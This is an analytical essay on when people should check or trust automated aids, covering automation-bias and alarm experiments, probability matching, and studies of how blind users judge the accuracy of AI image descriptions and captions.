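A person who would spot half the errors (*d* = 0.5) should stop checking at 96% accuracy rather than 98%. This matters most for novices and hard tasks, where people have reason to doubt that checking would help. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, which found that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In terms of the rule, such people estimate *p* as high and *d* as low.

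### Do people follow the rule?

Few people calculate whether a check is worthwhile, but they may still respond roughly to accuracy, stakes and effort. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance based on how accurate the system seems, how accurate the person expects to be alone, and what is at stake. They also point to research on "resource-rational" behaviour, which treats people as making reasonable use of limited time and mental capacity. When a task demands more than someone can process, they may accept the output without verifying it. People who take less pleasure in effortful thinking are more likely to over-rely, and *k*, the burden of checking, is presumably higher for them.

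In Skitka's laboratory experiment, the automated aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100, so checking was worthwhile only if the harm to the student from a mistake was more than about eight times the effort of a check. The students had nothing real at stake. Glancing at a gauge took little effort, but it competed with steering, and some students may reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth doing.

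Other behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that operators weigh the effort of checking against the risk of missing something. Skitka's students thought their aid missed more events than it did, so by that reasoning they should have checked more than its real accuracy required. In the 1992 experiment, people whose aid consistently missed nearly half of the faults should have watched the gauges much more closely than people whose aid consistently missed one in eight, but the researchers found no significant difference in how well they monitored.

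The rule also fails to explain a court case that Ibrahim and colleagues mention, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes. If it takes five, and the embarrassment and penalties are as bad as 100 hours of wasted work (both numbers are invented), skipping the check makes sense only if the model is right more than 99.9% of the time. The lawyers either greatly overestimated the model's accuracy or never considered checking. They may have overestimated it because, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, language models state fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts, and readers may take the polish as a sign of reliability.

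The rule is therefore better for judging whether a check was worth making than for predicting whether someone will make it. People respond to the right factors to some degree, but they often misjudge *p*, and sometimes they don't consider checking at all.

### When is skipping a check complacent?

If skipping a check can be sensible, a missed error does not prove that the operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000. An operator with several instruments has to divide her glances between them, and even if she does this optimally, she will miss some events that begin and end between glances. Researchers can therefore call her complacent only if they can show that she monitored the instruments less often than the optimal rate.

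The 1992 experiment is open to this objection. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss about half of the faults that the software failed to detect, however conscientious she was. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on how often the software fails, how much a missed fault matters, and how much her steering would suffer if she looked more often. The researchers measured how many faults people caught, but not how often they looked at the gauges, and did not calculate an optimal rate.

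The same data support a partial reply. People with the alternating aid caught far more faults than people with the constant one, and their steering and fuel management were no worse. The constant group could evidently have caught more faults without doing visibly worse on the other tasks, so its monitoring fell short of what was achievable, even if nobody knows the optimum.

People whose aid missed seven faults in every block detected a smaller share of the missed faults than people whose aid alternated in reliability and missed four and a half per block on average. Moray and Inagaki could answer that an alternating aid gives people a better reason to look, since its last ten minutes are a poor guide to the next ten. But this doesn't explain why the first group detected a smaller share when they had more faults to find.

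Manzey's life-support experiments offer a clearer standard because the simulation determines exactly which readings are needed to verify each diagnosis. Researchers can therefore measure how far a participant fell short of a complete check. But a complete check is not always optimal. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and opening the readings takes time away from other work, the best policy may be to open only some of them, or none. The experiments show that people check incompletely, but showing that they check too little would also require establishing the stakes, which the researchers choose in a simulation.

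Saving time or effort cannot justify the decisions of participants who opened the contradicting readings and still followed the aid, because they had already done the check. Their decisions are the clearest evidence in these experiments of bias in the ordinary sense, as opposed to a way of saving effort that sometimes leads to errors.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Experiments have mostly not supported many designers' hope that explanations would make AI systems safer by helping users spot bad reasoning. Bansal and others found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The explanations seem to have raised people's estimate of how likely the AI was to be right without helping them find its errors.

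Vasconcelos and others argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if checking with it takes noticeably less effort than doing the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

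When the mazes were easy, explanations made little difference because people could check the answer without them. When the mazes were hard, explanations that were easy to use reduced over-reliance, while those that took more effort to understand helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept wrong ones. These results match the rule because people checked more when *k* fell and when they had more to lose by being wrong.

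Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but when an explanation highlights a path, checking whether it crosses a wall is quick. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. An account of how the system reasoned may be clear and even accurate, and still give no way to tell whether the conclusion is true. For example, software can highlight the part of a mammogram behind its suggestion, but the radiologist must still judge whether the shadow there is a cancer.

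They also distinguish the outcome of relying on an aid from the strategy behind it. Like the man with the soup tins, a user who stops checking an aid that is 99% accurate has a sound strategy, even though she accepts a wrong answer once in every hundred uses.

Even with a good strategy and a good explanation, users still need something to check the output against. If an app tells a blind woman that it recognised her medicine from the name printed on the box, a sighted person could verify that explanation in a second, but she cannot.

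## Following an aid that cannot be checked

A blind woman who cannot check what an app tells her about a medicine box can only take the tablets or leave them. The checking rule does not help her, because it compares following an aid with checking it at a cost *k*, and she has no way to check.

### The threshold for acting

As before, the aid is right with probability *p*, acting on a right output gains *B*, and acting on a wrong one loses *C*. Suppose for now that leaving the output alone gains and loses nothing. Acting is then the better choice when

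*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 10 and *C* = 100, the threshold is 100 ÷ 110, or about 0.91. If the aid is right 95% of the time, acting is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 on average, so she should act. At 85% it is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so she should not. Acting on a wrong answer loses her ten times what acting on a right one gains, so she needs more than ten right answers for every wrong one. She gets 19 at 95% accuracy but fewer than six at 85%.

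Comparing these values with those of someone who can buy a perfect check for *k* = 2 shows how much the missing check costs her:

| Aid's accuracy (*p*) | Value of acting unchecked | Best she can do without a check | Best she could do with one | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −12.0 | 0 (leave it) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.85 | −6.5 | 0 (leave it) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 | −1.0 | 0 (leave it) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
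| 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.5 (act) | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 8.9 (act) | 8.9 | 0 |

People lose most from being unable to check an aid when it is good enough to be useful but not quite good enough to follow blindly. If an aid is right 99% of the time, checking it would not be worth the effort, and a very poor aid gives few right answers for a check to identify.

The threshold depends on what the output is about, even if the app and its accuracy stay the same. Suppose the right tin of soup is worth 2 to a man and opening the wrong one costs him 3. His threshold is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, and an app that is right 98% of the time clears it easily. For a heart tablet, suppose the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one costs 1,000. The threshold rises to about 0.99, and acting on the same app's word is worth 9.8 − 20 = −10.2. He should eat the soup and phone the pharmacist. (All these values are invented, and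 real ones are hard to pin down, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*.)

### Estimating accuracy without feedback

People usually have some idea of how bad a mistake would be for them. They have much less evidence for estimating *p*, and someone who rarely learns of an aid's errors has almost no evidence that could correct a bad estimate.

Suppose an app is right 90% of the time, and its user discovers one in five of its mistakes. In 100 uses it makes ten mistakes, but she discovers only two, counts the rest as correct and concludes that the app is right 98% of the time. With *B* = 10 and *C* = 100, she believes that acting on its output gains her 7.8 on average, when it actually loses her 1. Longer experience does not correct her estimate, because she keeps missing the same share of mistakes. In general, if she discovers a share *q* of the errors, her estimate settles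 at 1 − *q*(1 − *p*), which is close to 100% for any aid if *q* is small enough.

She may also blame something else for the errors she does discover. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which blind users of image description tools often blamed their own photograph when a low-stakes answer was wrong. They would then not count the error against the app. In another study it cites, some visually impaired people said that if a navigation aid made a mistake, they would put it away without deciding whether it was at fault.

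Feedback greatly improves people's estimates of an aid's accuracy, though it does not make them exact. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave 56 people 100 practice rounds with an alarm system that played a sound after each wrong response. Afterwards, the participants' estimates closely followed the alarms' real accuracy, but they were too low for alarms that were true 70% or 90% of the time and too high for alarms that were true 10% of the time.

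People who heard about every error were slightly too pessimistic about good alarms, and Skitka's students, who could see the gauges, were also too pessimistic. The app user in the example is too optimistic. People therefore do not always overrate automation. Whether they overrate or underrate it probably depends on how many of its failures they learn about.

### Alarms that nobody could check

Some alarms leave an operator in much the same position as the woman with the medicine box. A pilot who gets an icing alert, or a guard who gets a signal from a remote smoke detector, may have no other way to tell whether it is true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in total, first with participants who could not check the alarm and then with others who could.

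The participants worked in a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies by doing small subtractions while containers of finished product passed a control station. An alarm system showed a red light if it classified a container as faulty and a green light if not. The participant could send the container back for reworking or let it pass. The system caught 80% of faulty containers but also flagged 40% of the good ones.

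The researchers gave all five groups the same detector and changed only how common faults were, from 5% of containers to 81%. This alone raised the share of red lights that were true from 10% to 90%. The *p* that matters to a user therefore depends on where she uses the aid as well as on how well it works. If an app detects mould equally well in any kitchen, its reports of mould will be right more often in a kitchen full of old food.

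In the first experiment, 56 people could not check whether a light was right. They practised with feedback, and the researchers then showed them the true counts of right and wrong lights, so they knew *p*. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, and the points were exchanged for money. Because the gains and losses were equal, the threshold was 0.5. The best policy was therefore to respond to every red light if more than half were right and to ignore them all if fewer than half were.

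Of the 21 participants whose red-light alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to at least 90% of them. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them. There was one such person in each of the three groups, including the group whose alarms were false 90% of the time.

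Manzey and colleagues call ignoring the alarms rational under these payoffs, and it also left people more time for the ordering task. They add that it is not rational for safety, because in a real plant a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm. If ignoring a true alarm would be a disaster, the threshold for responding is lower, and even a 10% chance that the alarm is true can justify a response.

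The green lights produced the clearest case of over-reliance. In the group where 81% of containers were faulty, a green light was right only 41% of the time, so the best policy, even without a way to check, was to treat the container as faulty. Only two of the ten people in that group overrode nearly all the green lights. The other eight let at least some containers pass on a green light, although they had seen the figures.

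### Matching and what it costs

Many people who follow an aid only some of the time respond to about 70% of its alarms if they think 70% are true, a behavior psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

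Matching, or following an aid only as often as it is right, wastes information. Suppose a user has two options and an aid that picks the right one 70% of the time. If she always follows it, she is right 70% of the time. If she follows it on a random 70% of occasions, she is right only 58% of the time, because she is right both when she follows it and it is right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and when she goes against it and it is wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

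For an aid with accuracy *p*, matching gives a proportion *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of correct answers, which is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) less than always following the aid would give. The loss is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the aid is 75% accurate. It falls to 8 points at 90% accuracy and about 2 at 98%, so matching does little harm with a very accurate aid.

If there are more than two options, going against the aid is usually worse. A man who rejects the app's answer about one of 20 different tins still does not know which tin he is holding. Without some other clue, he would do no better than chance.

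In the alarm experiment without a check, the people who mixed their responses did not match exactly. They generally responded more often than the share of true alarms would suggest:

| Share of red lights that were true | Share that people with mixed responses responded to | Correct if they chose at random | Correct under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 90% (ignore all) |
| 30% | 47% | 51% | 70% (ignore all) |
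| 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% (any) |
| 70% | 84% | 64% | 70% (respond to all) |

The last two columns are calculated from the response rates; the researchers did not report these scores. Matching leads people to rely too little on good alarms and too much on poor ones. At 50%, matching did not lower scores on the alarm task, so people in that group who mixed their responses made no mistake on that task, although they could have spent the time on orders.

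Manzey and colleagues also found that a group's average can be misleading. The average response rates in the groups with the poorer alarms looked almost exactly like matching, but those groups included some people who ignored nearly every alarm and others who responded often. Wiczorek and Manzey had described the same pattern in 2010 as a kind of probability matching. The two reports have the same five groups, the same number of men and women, and the same average age, so they almost certainly describe the same people, and the later report corrects the earlier one.

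Of the 56 participants, 21 (38%) mixed their responses, compared with 90% in the 1995 study. The later participants knew the exact share of true alarms, which may have made the better policy easier to see, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

People match probabilities even when the best policy is very simple. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) told 120 students that a computer had drawn 30 green and 10 red marbles from a bag (or 30 red and 10 green), or showed them the draws one at a time. The students then guessed the colours of 20 more draws and earned 50 cents for each correct guess. Someone who always guessed the more common colour would expect 15 correct guesses and $7.50, while someone who guessed it 15 times and the other colour five times would expect 12.5 and $6.25. After excluding some participants, Koehler and James counted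 46 who matched exactly and 14 who always chose the more common colour.

People may match because they are looking for a pattern, which would be sensible if the outcomes had one. Koehler and James tested this by giving some participants only the totals, so they could not find a pattern, and asking some only how many times they would guess each colour, so they could not use one. These participants matched just as much. When the researchers later described both strategies, 18 of the 46 exact matchers ranked always choosing the likelier colour as better. Matching seems to come to mind first, and many people never think of the alternative until someone mentions it.

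The defence would still hold for an aid whose mistakes follow a pattern the user can detect. If an app is right 95% of the time in daylight and 45% of the time in a dark room, a person who follows it in daylight and goes against it in the dark is not matching, even if her overall response rate looks the same as a matcher's.

### The same alarms with a check

Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new participants a menu that showed whether a container was faulty. The information was always correct, but opening the menu took about eight seconds, during which participants could not work on orders.

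Being able to check nearly eliminated ignored alarms. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one whose alarms were true 90% of the time. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, nobody ignored more than 90% of them. These groups made the right decision on 98% and 95% of red lights, whereas the best policy without checking would have been right on 90% and 70%.

They even checked more than was best for their own earnings. When only one red light in ten was correct, ignoring a red light without checking lost four points one time in ten, or 0.4 points on average. In the first experiment, people with the poorer alarms completed about 75 orders in 13 minutes, so the eight seconds spent checking were worth roughly three-quarters of an order, or 1.1 points, which was more than checking saved. Manzey and colleagues suggest that participants saw missing a fault as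 worse than reworking a good container, although both lost the same number of points. The story about a chemical plant may have encouraged this.

Groups with the most reliable alarms did worse than those with the least reliable. The groups whose red lights were correct 70% and 90% of the time responded correctly to 82% and 87% of them, respectively, because they acted on many without checking. The 90% group would have done at least as well by following every alarm.

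Two further experiments with 60 people each made checking harder. Nearly doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, made little difference. As in the monitoring experiments, competing tasks reduced checking more than the effort of the check did. With a third task added, a quarter of participants went back to ignoring more than 90% of alarms when nine in ten were false, and people now acted on most alarms without checking when 70% were true.

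These results suggest that much of the blind following and blind ignoring in the first experiment happened because people could not check the alarms. Similar people with the same alarms behaved very differently when they could check them.

### "Verification disability" and "compelled reliance"

*Playing telephone with generative models* (Elavsky and Bearfield, 2025) introduced the term "verification disability" for when a person depends on an AI model but lacks adequate means to test its output. The term comes from the social model of disability, which locates disability in the barriers around a person rather than in the body. In this sense, a sighted analyst who receives only a model's summary of a chart has a verification disability, while a blind analyst who also has the data in an accessible table may not.

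When users cannot check a model's output, the result is "compelled reliance," meaning they have no reasonable alternative to trusting the model entirely. Elavsky and Bearfield argue that this happens because models are mostly correct. Always trusting a mostly correct system leads to better outcomes overall than always distrusting it, so trusting it is generally reasonable, but users then accept its errors without being able to detect them.

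They illustrated the problem with a version of the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. They started with Elavsky's 2017 bar chart of money lost to theft in the United States. It showed four kinds of property crime, from $0.34 billion for robbery to $5.3 billion for larceny, and "> 19" billion for wages that employers had illegally withheld. They asked a model to describe the chart, had it draw the chart from that description in a new chat, and repeated both steps. They used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced, alone and in combination, and reported the two sequences in which one model did everything.

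The models lost or changed some of the information. The "greater than" sign that marked 19 as a lower bound went missing, and GPT-4o changed the figure to 19.1. Claude's last chart had 5.5, 4.5, 4 and 0.5 where the original had 5.3, 4.1, 3.8 and 0.34. Neither model mentioned at first that the bars hung downwards to suggest loss. When Elavsky and Bearfield asked for a description for a blind person, both models left out significant details and attributed some of the data to an "Economic Policy Foundation" instead of the Economic Policy Institute, probably because the original contained the typo "EPF".

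A listener could not have caught most of these errors by ear. In fact, 19.1 sounds more careful than "more than 19".

But the game exaggerates the danger for a blind reader, who would normally ask for a description of the original chart. The first descriptions from both models gave all five figures correctly and kept the wage figure as a minimum. The numbers changed later, after a model had redrawn the chart from words. The main message, that wage theft exceeds the other four together, survived throughout. Elavsky and Bearfield present their observations as a provocation, not a controlled experiment. The exercise used one chart and no human participants, so it illustrates how errors can pass unnoticed but provides no evidence about how people rely on descriptions.

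If "mostly correct" means right more than half the time, their argument for trusting a mostly correct system also requires that a wrong answer do no more harm than a right one does good. An app that is right 98% of the time is mostly correct, but the man with the heart tablets should still not follow it if he can safely leave the tablets alone.

That last condition matters because doing nothing is seldom free. If leaving the output alone costs *A*, acting is better when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > −*A*, and the threshold falls to

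(*C* − *A*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose again that *B* = 10 and *C* = 100, but that missing tonight's dose would mean a loss of 60. The threshold drops from 0.91 to 0.36. An app with 85% accuracy, which she should have ignored before, is now worth following because acting on its advice loses 6.5 on average, while doing nothing loses 60. She can be right to rely on the app even if she doesn't trust it at all. This gives "compelled reliance" a precise meaning, which is that a reasonable person will follow a less accurate aid as the loss from doing nothing grows.

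### Is it a bias?

One side of the dispute holds that following an aid when there is no alternative is not a bias, because the person has ignored no evidence. This follows from the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues defend. The alarm results also support it, since someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones can't do better by judging each alarm than by following all of them or none. Manzey and colleagues conclude that where checking is impossible, designers should automate the response to alarms that are mostly true, and that where misses are dangerous, operators should have binding orders. Airline pilots already have such orders for their collision-avoidance system and must usually respond to every alert.

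Others argue that people who cannot check an aid can still rely on it too much, in at least three ways. They may overestimate *p*, fail to adjust to the stakes, or discard the weak evidence they do have.

The evidence that users overestimate a tool's accuracy is weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which blind and low-vision participants who believed a recognition tool was right were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. But people who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones should be equally certain of both, and their certainty is excessive only if it exceeds the tool's average accuracy on outputs like these. The stronger argument for overestimation is that some errors are never discovered, so anyone who assumes an output is correct because no error has come to light will be too optimistic.

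People seem to adjust to the stakes somewhat. The students in the 1995 study heard alarms of low, medium and high urgency, and *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that urgency changed their response rates modestly but significantly. It is impossible to judge whether the change was too small, because colours and sounds conveyed the urgency, not known gains and losses. The reluctance to ignore alarms in the chemical plant also suggests that people adjust, since participants reacted to imagined stakes that their points did not reflect. A blind user who follows an app about soup but not about tablets is doing what the threshold requires. If she follows it equally readily about both, she is over-relying on it for one of them or needs the tablets badly.

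The case for "no bias" is weakest when users have weak evidence of their own, and they usually have some. Suppose an app that is right 95% of the time tells a woman that the box in her hand is the one she opened yesterday, but the box feels nearly empty. She could be misremembering, so this doesn't prove the app wrong, but suppose such a mismatch is four times as likely when the app is wrong as when it is right. Before she picked up the box, the odds were 19 to 1 that the app would be right. Now they are 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 0.83. That is below her threshold of 0.91, so she should leave the tablets alone. If she ignores the weight of the box because the app sounded sure, she makes the same mistake as the pilot who overlooks the flight instruments, on a smaller scale.

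An observer who knows only that she took the wrong tablets cannot tell which explanation applies. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that operators' complacency often seems the natural explanation for the harmful effects of automation, but that the cause may instead be complex mechanisms in how people make decisions.

The first side is right that the name "automation bias" doesn't fit, since a person with nowhere to search has no search to replace. But she can still rely on the aid unreasonably. The participants who believed their green lights knew the odds and had no way to check, and they still relied on the lights too much. The threshold is the standard for recognising this kind of over-reliance.

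### What would decide between the two sides

How often blind users make this mistake has to be measured, but counting the false answers they accept is not enough, because the man with the soup tins accepts every false answer he gets without making this mistake.

A better experiment would give blind participants descriptions they cannot check, from an aid whose accuracy the researchers control, and ask them whether to act on each one. It would vary the gain, the loss and the aid's accuracy, and ask participants how often they thought the aid was right. If they acted whenever their estimate exceeded the accuracy needed to justify acting, but their estimates were too high, the problem would be missing feedback, and telling them the aid's error rate should fix it. If they acted just as often when the loss from a mistake was a hundred times larger, telling them the error rate would not be enough.

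The researchers could also plant faint clues, such as a box that weighs too little for the contents the aid lists. People who use weak evidence well should decline to follow the aid more often when a clue contradicts it, and this increase should be larger when the stakes are high. Some participants should be able to buy a real check. If they bought it when it was worth the price and their errors mostly disappeared, their earlier reliance on the aid would seem to have been forced by the lack of a way to check it.

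The alarm experiments included parts of this design, but their sighted participants had a single scale of payoffs, knew how often the lights were right, and lost only points if they ignored an alarm. Researchers can't set the threshold for blind users without measuring the consequences of going without an answer, including the wait for a sighted person and any dose missed in the meantime.

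## How people judge an output when they cannot see its source

A blind person who hears an app's description has to judge how likely it is to be true before deciding whether to act on it. She starts from her general impression of the app and can adjust it for each answer, based on whether the answer fits what she already knows and how detailed, well written and confident it is. The result is the answer's plausibility, meaning how likely it seems to be true to someone who cannot see the source. A cue helps her only if it differs between right and wrong answers, so she can't rely on the amount of detail if the app's wrong answers are as detailed as its right ones.

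### Explaining away a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind Twitter users, aged 24 to 57, read their own feeds on their phones. They then gave them the same 14 tweets, each with a picture and a caption generated by Microsoft software. Six of the captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong. They told participants that an algorithm had written the captions and that some would be wrong. They also explained that an opening such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed how confident the algorithm was.

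In one of the tweets, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us" and urged her followers to prove them wrong. The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The caption, which began with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a trick on a skateboard at night. One participant, a 56-year-old woman, made sense of this by supposing that the skateboarder was an older man, which would suit a line about best days being over, though the caption didn't mention his age.

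In another tweet, the New York Times asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with its arm around the other, and the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man suggested that the tennis player might be gay. Another found the racquet intriguing and thought the linked article might explain it, since he couldn't.

When a caption clashed with its tweet, participants generally invented a connection instead of suspecting the caption. This can be reasonable, because people post strange pictures on purpose. In a later experiment, the same researchers used a tweet about interpreting political events whose caption described "a table topped with plates of food and Donald Trump". The picture did show a laid dinner table with a cut-out of Trump's head on it, so someone who rejected every odd caption would have wrongly rejected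 this one. Still, participants had heard a general warning, and the skateboard caption came with a specific one, so an error was at least as good an explanation for that caption as an elderly person actually skateboarding.

Participants also described themselves as more sceptical than they were. The woman who imagined the older man said that she trusted the captions only 50% and didn't retweet a photo until her daughter had looked at it. Yet she said she would probably have retweeted Clinton's tweet, believing it showed a skateboarder. Her rule was to ask when she didn't know what a photo showed, but she may have felt that she knew this one once she had explained the skateboarder to herself.

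Another participant said that he trusted a caption when it made sense and doubted it when he couldn't see how it related to the tweet. That is a reasonable method, but participants mostly didn't apply it while reading the tweets.

The study's six participants had nothing at stake and were describing what they would have done. MacLeod and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently outside the lab. The researchers also asked participants to think aloud, which may encourage people to give explanations they would not otherwise have produced.

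The later experiment, run online with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users, mainly compared ways of wording the captions' confidence. Participants trusted captions that fit their tweets only slightly more than captions that clashed with them (an average of 2.0 against 1.9 on a three-point scale). They evidently used fit with the context as a cue but gave it little weight.

### When fit is a good guide

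The researchers chose the ten tweets in the online experiment so that four captions suited the tweet, four clashed with it and two fell in between. All four clashing captions were at least partly wrong. One described a person on a surfboard in a skate park, but the picture showed the text of a poem. Another mentioned a horse in a green field, but the picture showed an alligator on a golf course.

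The captions that fit their tweets were less reliable than they sounded. One, for a photo posted in reply to a request for wildlife pictures, described a bear swimming when the photo showed two otters. Another identified broccoli in a plate of pasta with pesto and basil, and a third mentioned one cat when there were three. So although a mismatch between caption and tweet was strong evidence of an error, a good fit was only weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers picked extreme cases, so the proportions in an ordinary feed would be different.

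The less often wrong descriptions fit what a user already knows, the more likely it is that a description that fits is right. In an invented example, an app's descriptions are right 90% of the time. Right descriptions fit what the user knows 95% of the time, and wrong ones fit 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 descriptions, 855 are right and fit, and 20 are wrong and fit, so a description that fits is right about 98% of the time (855 out of 875).

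| How often a wrong description fits | Chance that a fitting description is right | Chance that a clashing description is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 36% |
| 50% | 94% | 47% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

In the top row, fit is a valuable cue. The woman who needs a probability of 0.91 before she takes a tablet shouldn't act on the app's answer alone, but she can if the answer also fits. In the bottom row, a good fit should barely change her confidence in the answer.

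Newer models that describe images probably belong nearer the bottom row than the captioning software of 2016 does. That software used only the picture, so there was no particular reason for its mistakes to fit the tweet. Newer models also receive the user's question, so their mistakes tend to fit the question.

In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected answers from expert human describers and six AI models to questions that blind people had submitted with photos. One person had asked for the make, model and licence plate of a car. OpenAI's GPT-4V named a Chevrolet Corvette and declined to read the plate. Google's Gemini named a Chevrolet Cavalier and gave a full plate number. The human expert saw a white Chrysler whose model wasn't visible and a blurry plate that seemed to have four numbers. All three answers fit the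 question, but at most one can be right about the car.

People can still notice a large error when an answer doesn't fit what they already know. One person submitted a photo of a packet of non-dairy cheese and asked for its expiry date. An expert wrote that the date wasn't visible, but Gemini gave a date in 2023. The photo collection dates from 2018, so the buyer would probably have found that date absurd. If the answer had been wrong by only three weeks, the buyer would have had no reason to doubt it.

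### What past answers teach

People also judge an answer by what they know of the app's past performance. Before hearing the correct descriptions, the man who was intrigued by the tennis racquet said he would understand if it turned out to be a beach ball or a badminton paddle. He expected the software to confuse things that look alike, and two marble statues were far from the mistakes he had in mind.

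When the researchers described the real pictures, the man who judged captions by whether they made sense said he didn't have much confidence in the captions if they could be that wrong. He changed his mind about the software only after a sighted person told him about the errors. Even so, he preferred more information that might be wrong to less information that was reliable, because he wanted to decide for himself what to trust.

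The participants in the online experiment got no such help before they gave their opinion. Six of the ten captions they heard named something that wasn't in the picture, such as a bear or broccoli. Afterwards, they rated their overall trust in the captions at an average of 3.9 out of 5.

### Detail and tone

Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers from the expert describers, GPT-4V and Gemini. (Newer models have replaced the versions they used.) The raters formed four groups:

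- blind and low-vision people who had only the question and the answer
- blind and low-vision people who also had a short description of the photo, written by a crowd worker
- sighted people who had only the question and the answer
- sighted people who also saw the photo

Each person ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions, then scored 36 answers to different questions for relevance, helpfulness, fluency and plausibility. The sighted people who could see the photo scored correctness instead of plausibility.

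The blind raters gave all three sources high plausibility scores, averaging 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sighted raters who saw the photos scored Gemini significantly lower than the other two for correctness and helpfulness, and explained that its answers contained wrong information.

In interviews, blind raters said their trust depended on how detailed an answer was and whether it expressed uncertainty. The long answers from GPT-4V and the experts seemed more likely to be correct because of their detail, but those answers also mentioned more often that a photo was blurry, which lowered trust. Gemini's answers were short, but the raters trusted them because the answers rarely expressed doubt. This probably explains why the three sources earned similar levels of trust. Detail was a useful clue in this experiment, since Gemini's answers were both the shortest and the least accurate.

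An automatic comparison gives a rough idea of how far apart the sources really were. Huh and colleagues had another model, GPT-4, score the same answers by comparing them with crowd workers' short answers. GPT-4V scored 0.76, the experts 0.71 and Gemini 0.63. These scores agreed only moderately with human judgements of correctness, so they can't show exactly how much too high 0.84 was.

Some separate evidence suggests that detail makes answers more believable. In a preliminary survey, eight blind people compared short answers from crowd workers with long answers from the experts. They preferred the long answers 75% of the time and rated them more plausible (2.68 out of 3, compared with 2.38). However, the long answers also scored much higher for clarity, which may explain part of the difference.

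Whether users should trust detail depends on why it is there. A person describing a photo usually writes more when she can see more, so a long description suggests a clear photo. A model may write at length by default, whatever the photo is like, and then users can infer little about the photo from the length. GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words, compared with 41 for the experts and 16 for Gemini. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 418 exchanges between 11 blind people and Be My AI, the app's replies were typically more than ten times as long as what the users had typed or said. The app had no setting for reply length.

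Extra detail also creates more chances to be wrong. If each detail is 97% likely to be right, independently of the others, a description with two details is entirely correct 94% of the time, and one with ten details only 74% of the time. A listener who finds the longer description more believable as a whole is mistaken, although its main point may be just as reliable.

Tone can be informative too, if the speaker expresses doubt at the right moments. Crowd workers had marked 230 of the 600 questions in the full collection, or 38%, as unanswerable, often because the photo was poor. Huh and colleagues used an automatic classifier to count how often each source commented on the quality of the image:

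| Source | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-4V | 56% | 67% |
| Gemini | 5% | 6% |

These figures imply that when an expert mentioned the quality of a photo, the chance that the question was unanswerable rose from 38% to about 56%. When GPT-4V mentioned it, the chance rose only to about 43%, because GPT-4V also commented on most photos that were good enough. Gemini hardly ever commented, so the absence of a comment did not indicate a clear photo. The blind raters were right to treat a remark about blur as a warning, but they had little reason to trust Gemini more for omitting such remarks.

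### Is the cause blindness or the missing source?

If blind raters find wrong answers plausible only because they can't see the photo, sighted people who can't see it either should respond the same way. The ratings from sighted people who didn't see the photo are a partial test of this explanation.

Huh and colleagues concluded that sighted people without the image were not a strong proxy for blind raters. Blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did, and extra details less relevant. So the missing image may not fully explain blind raters' judgments.

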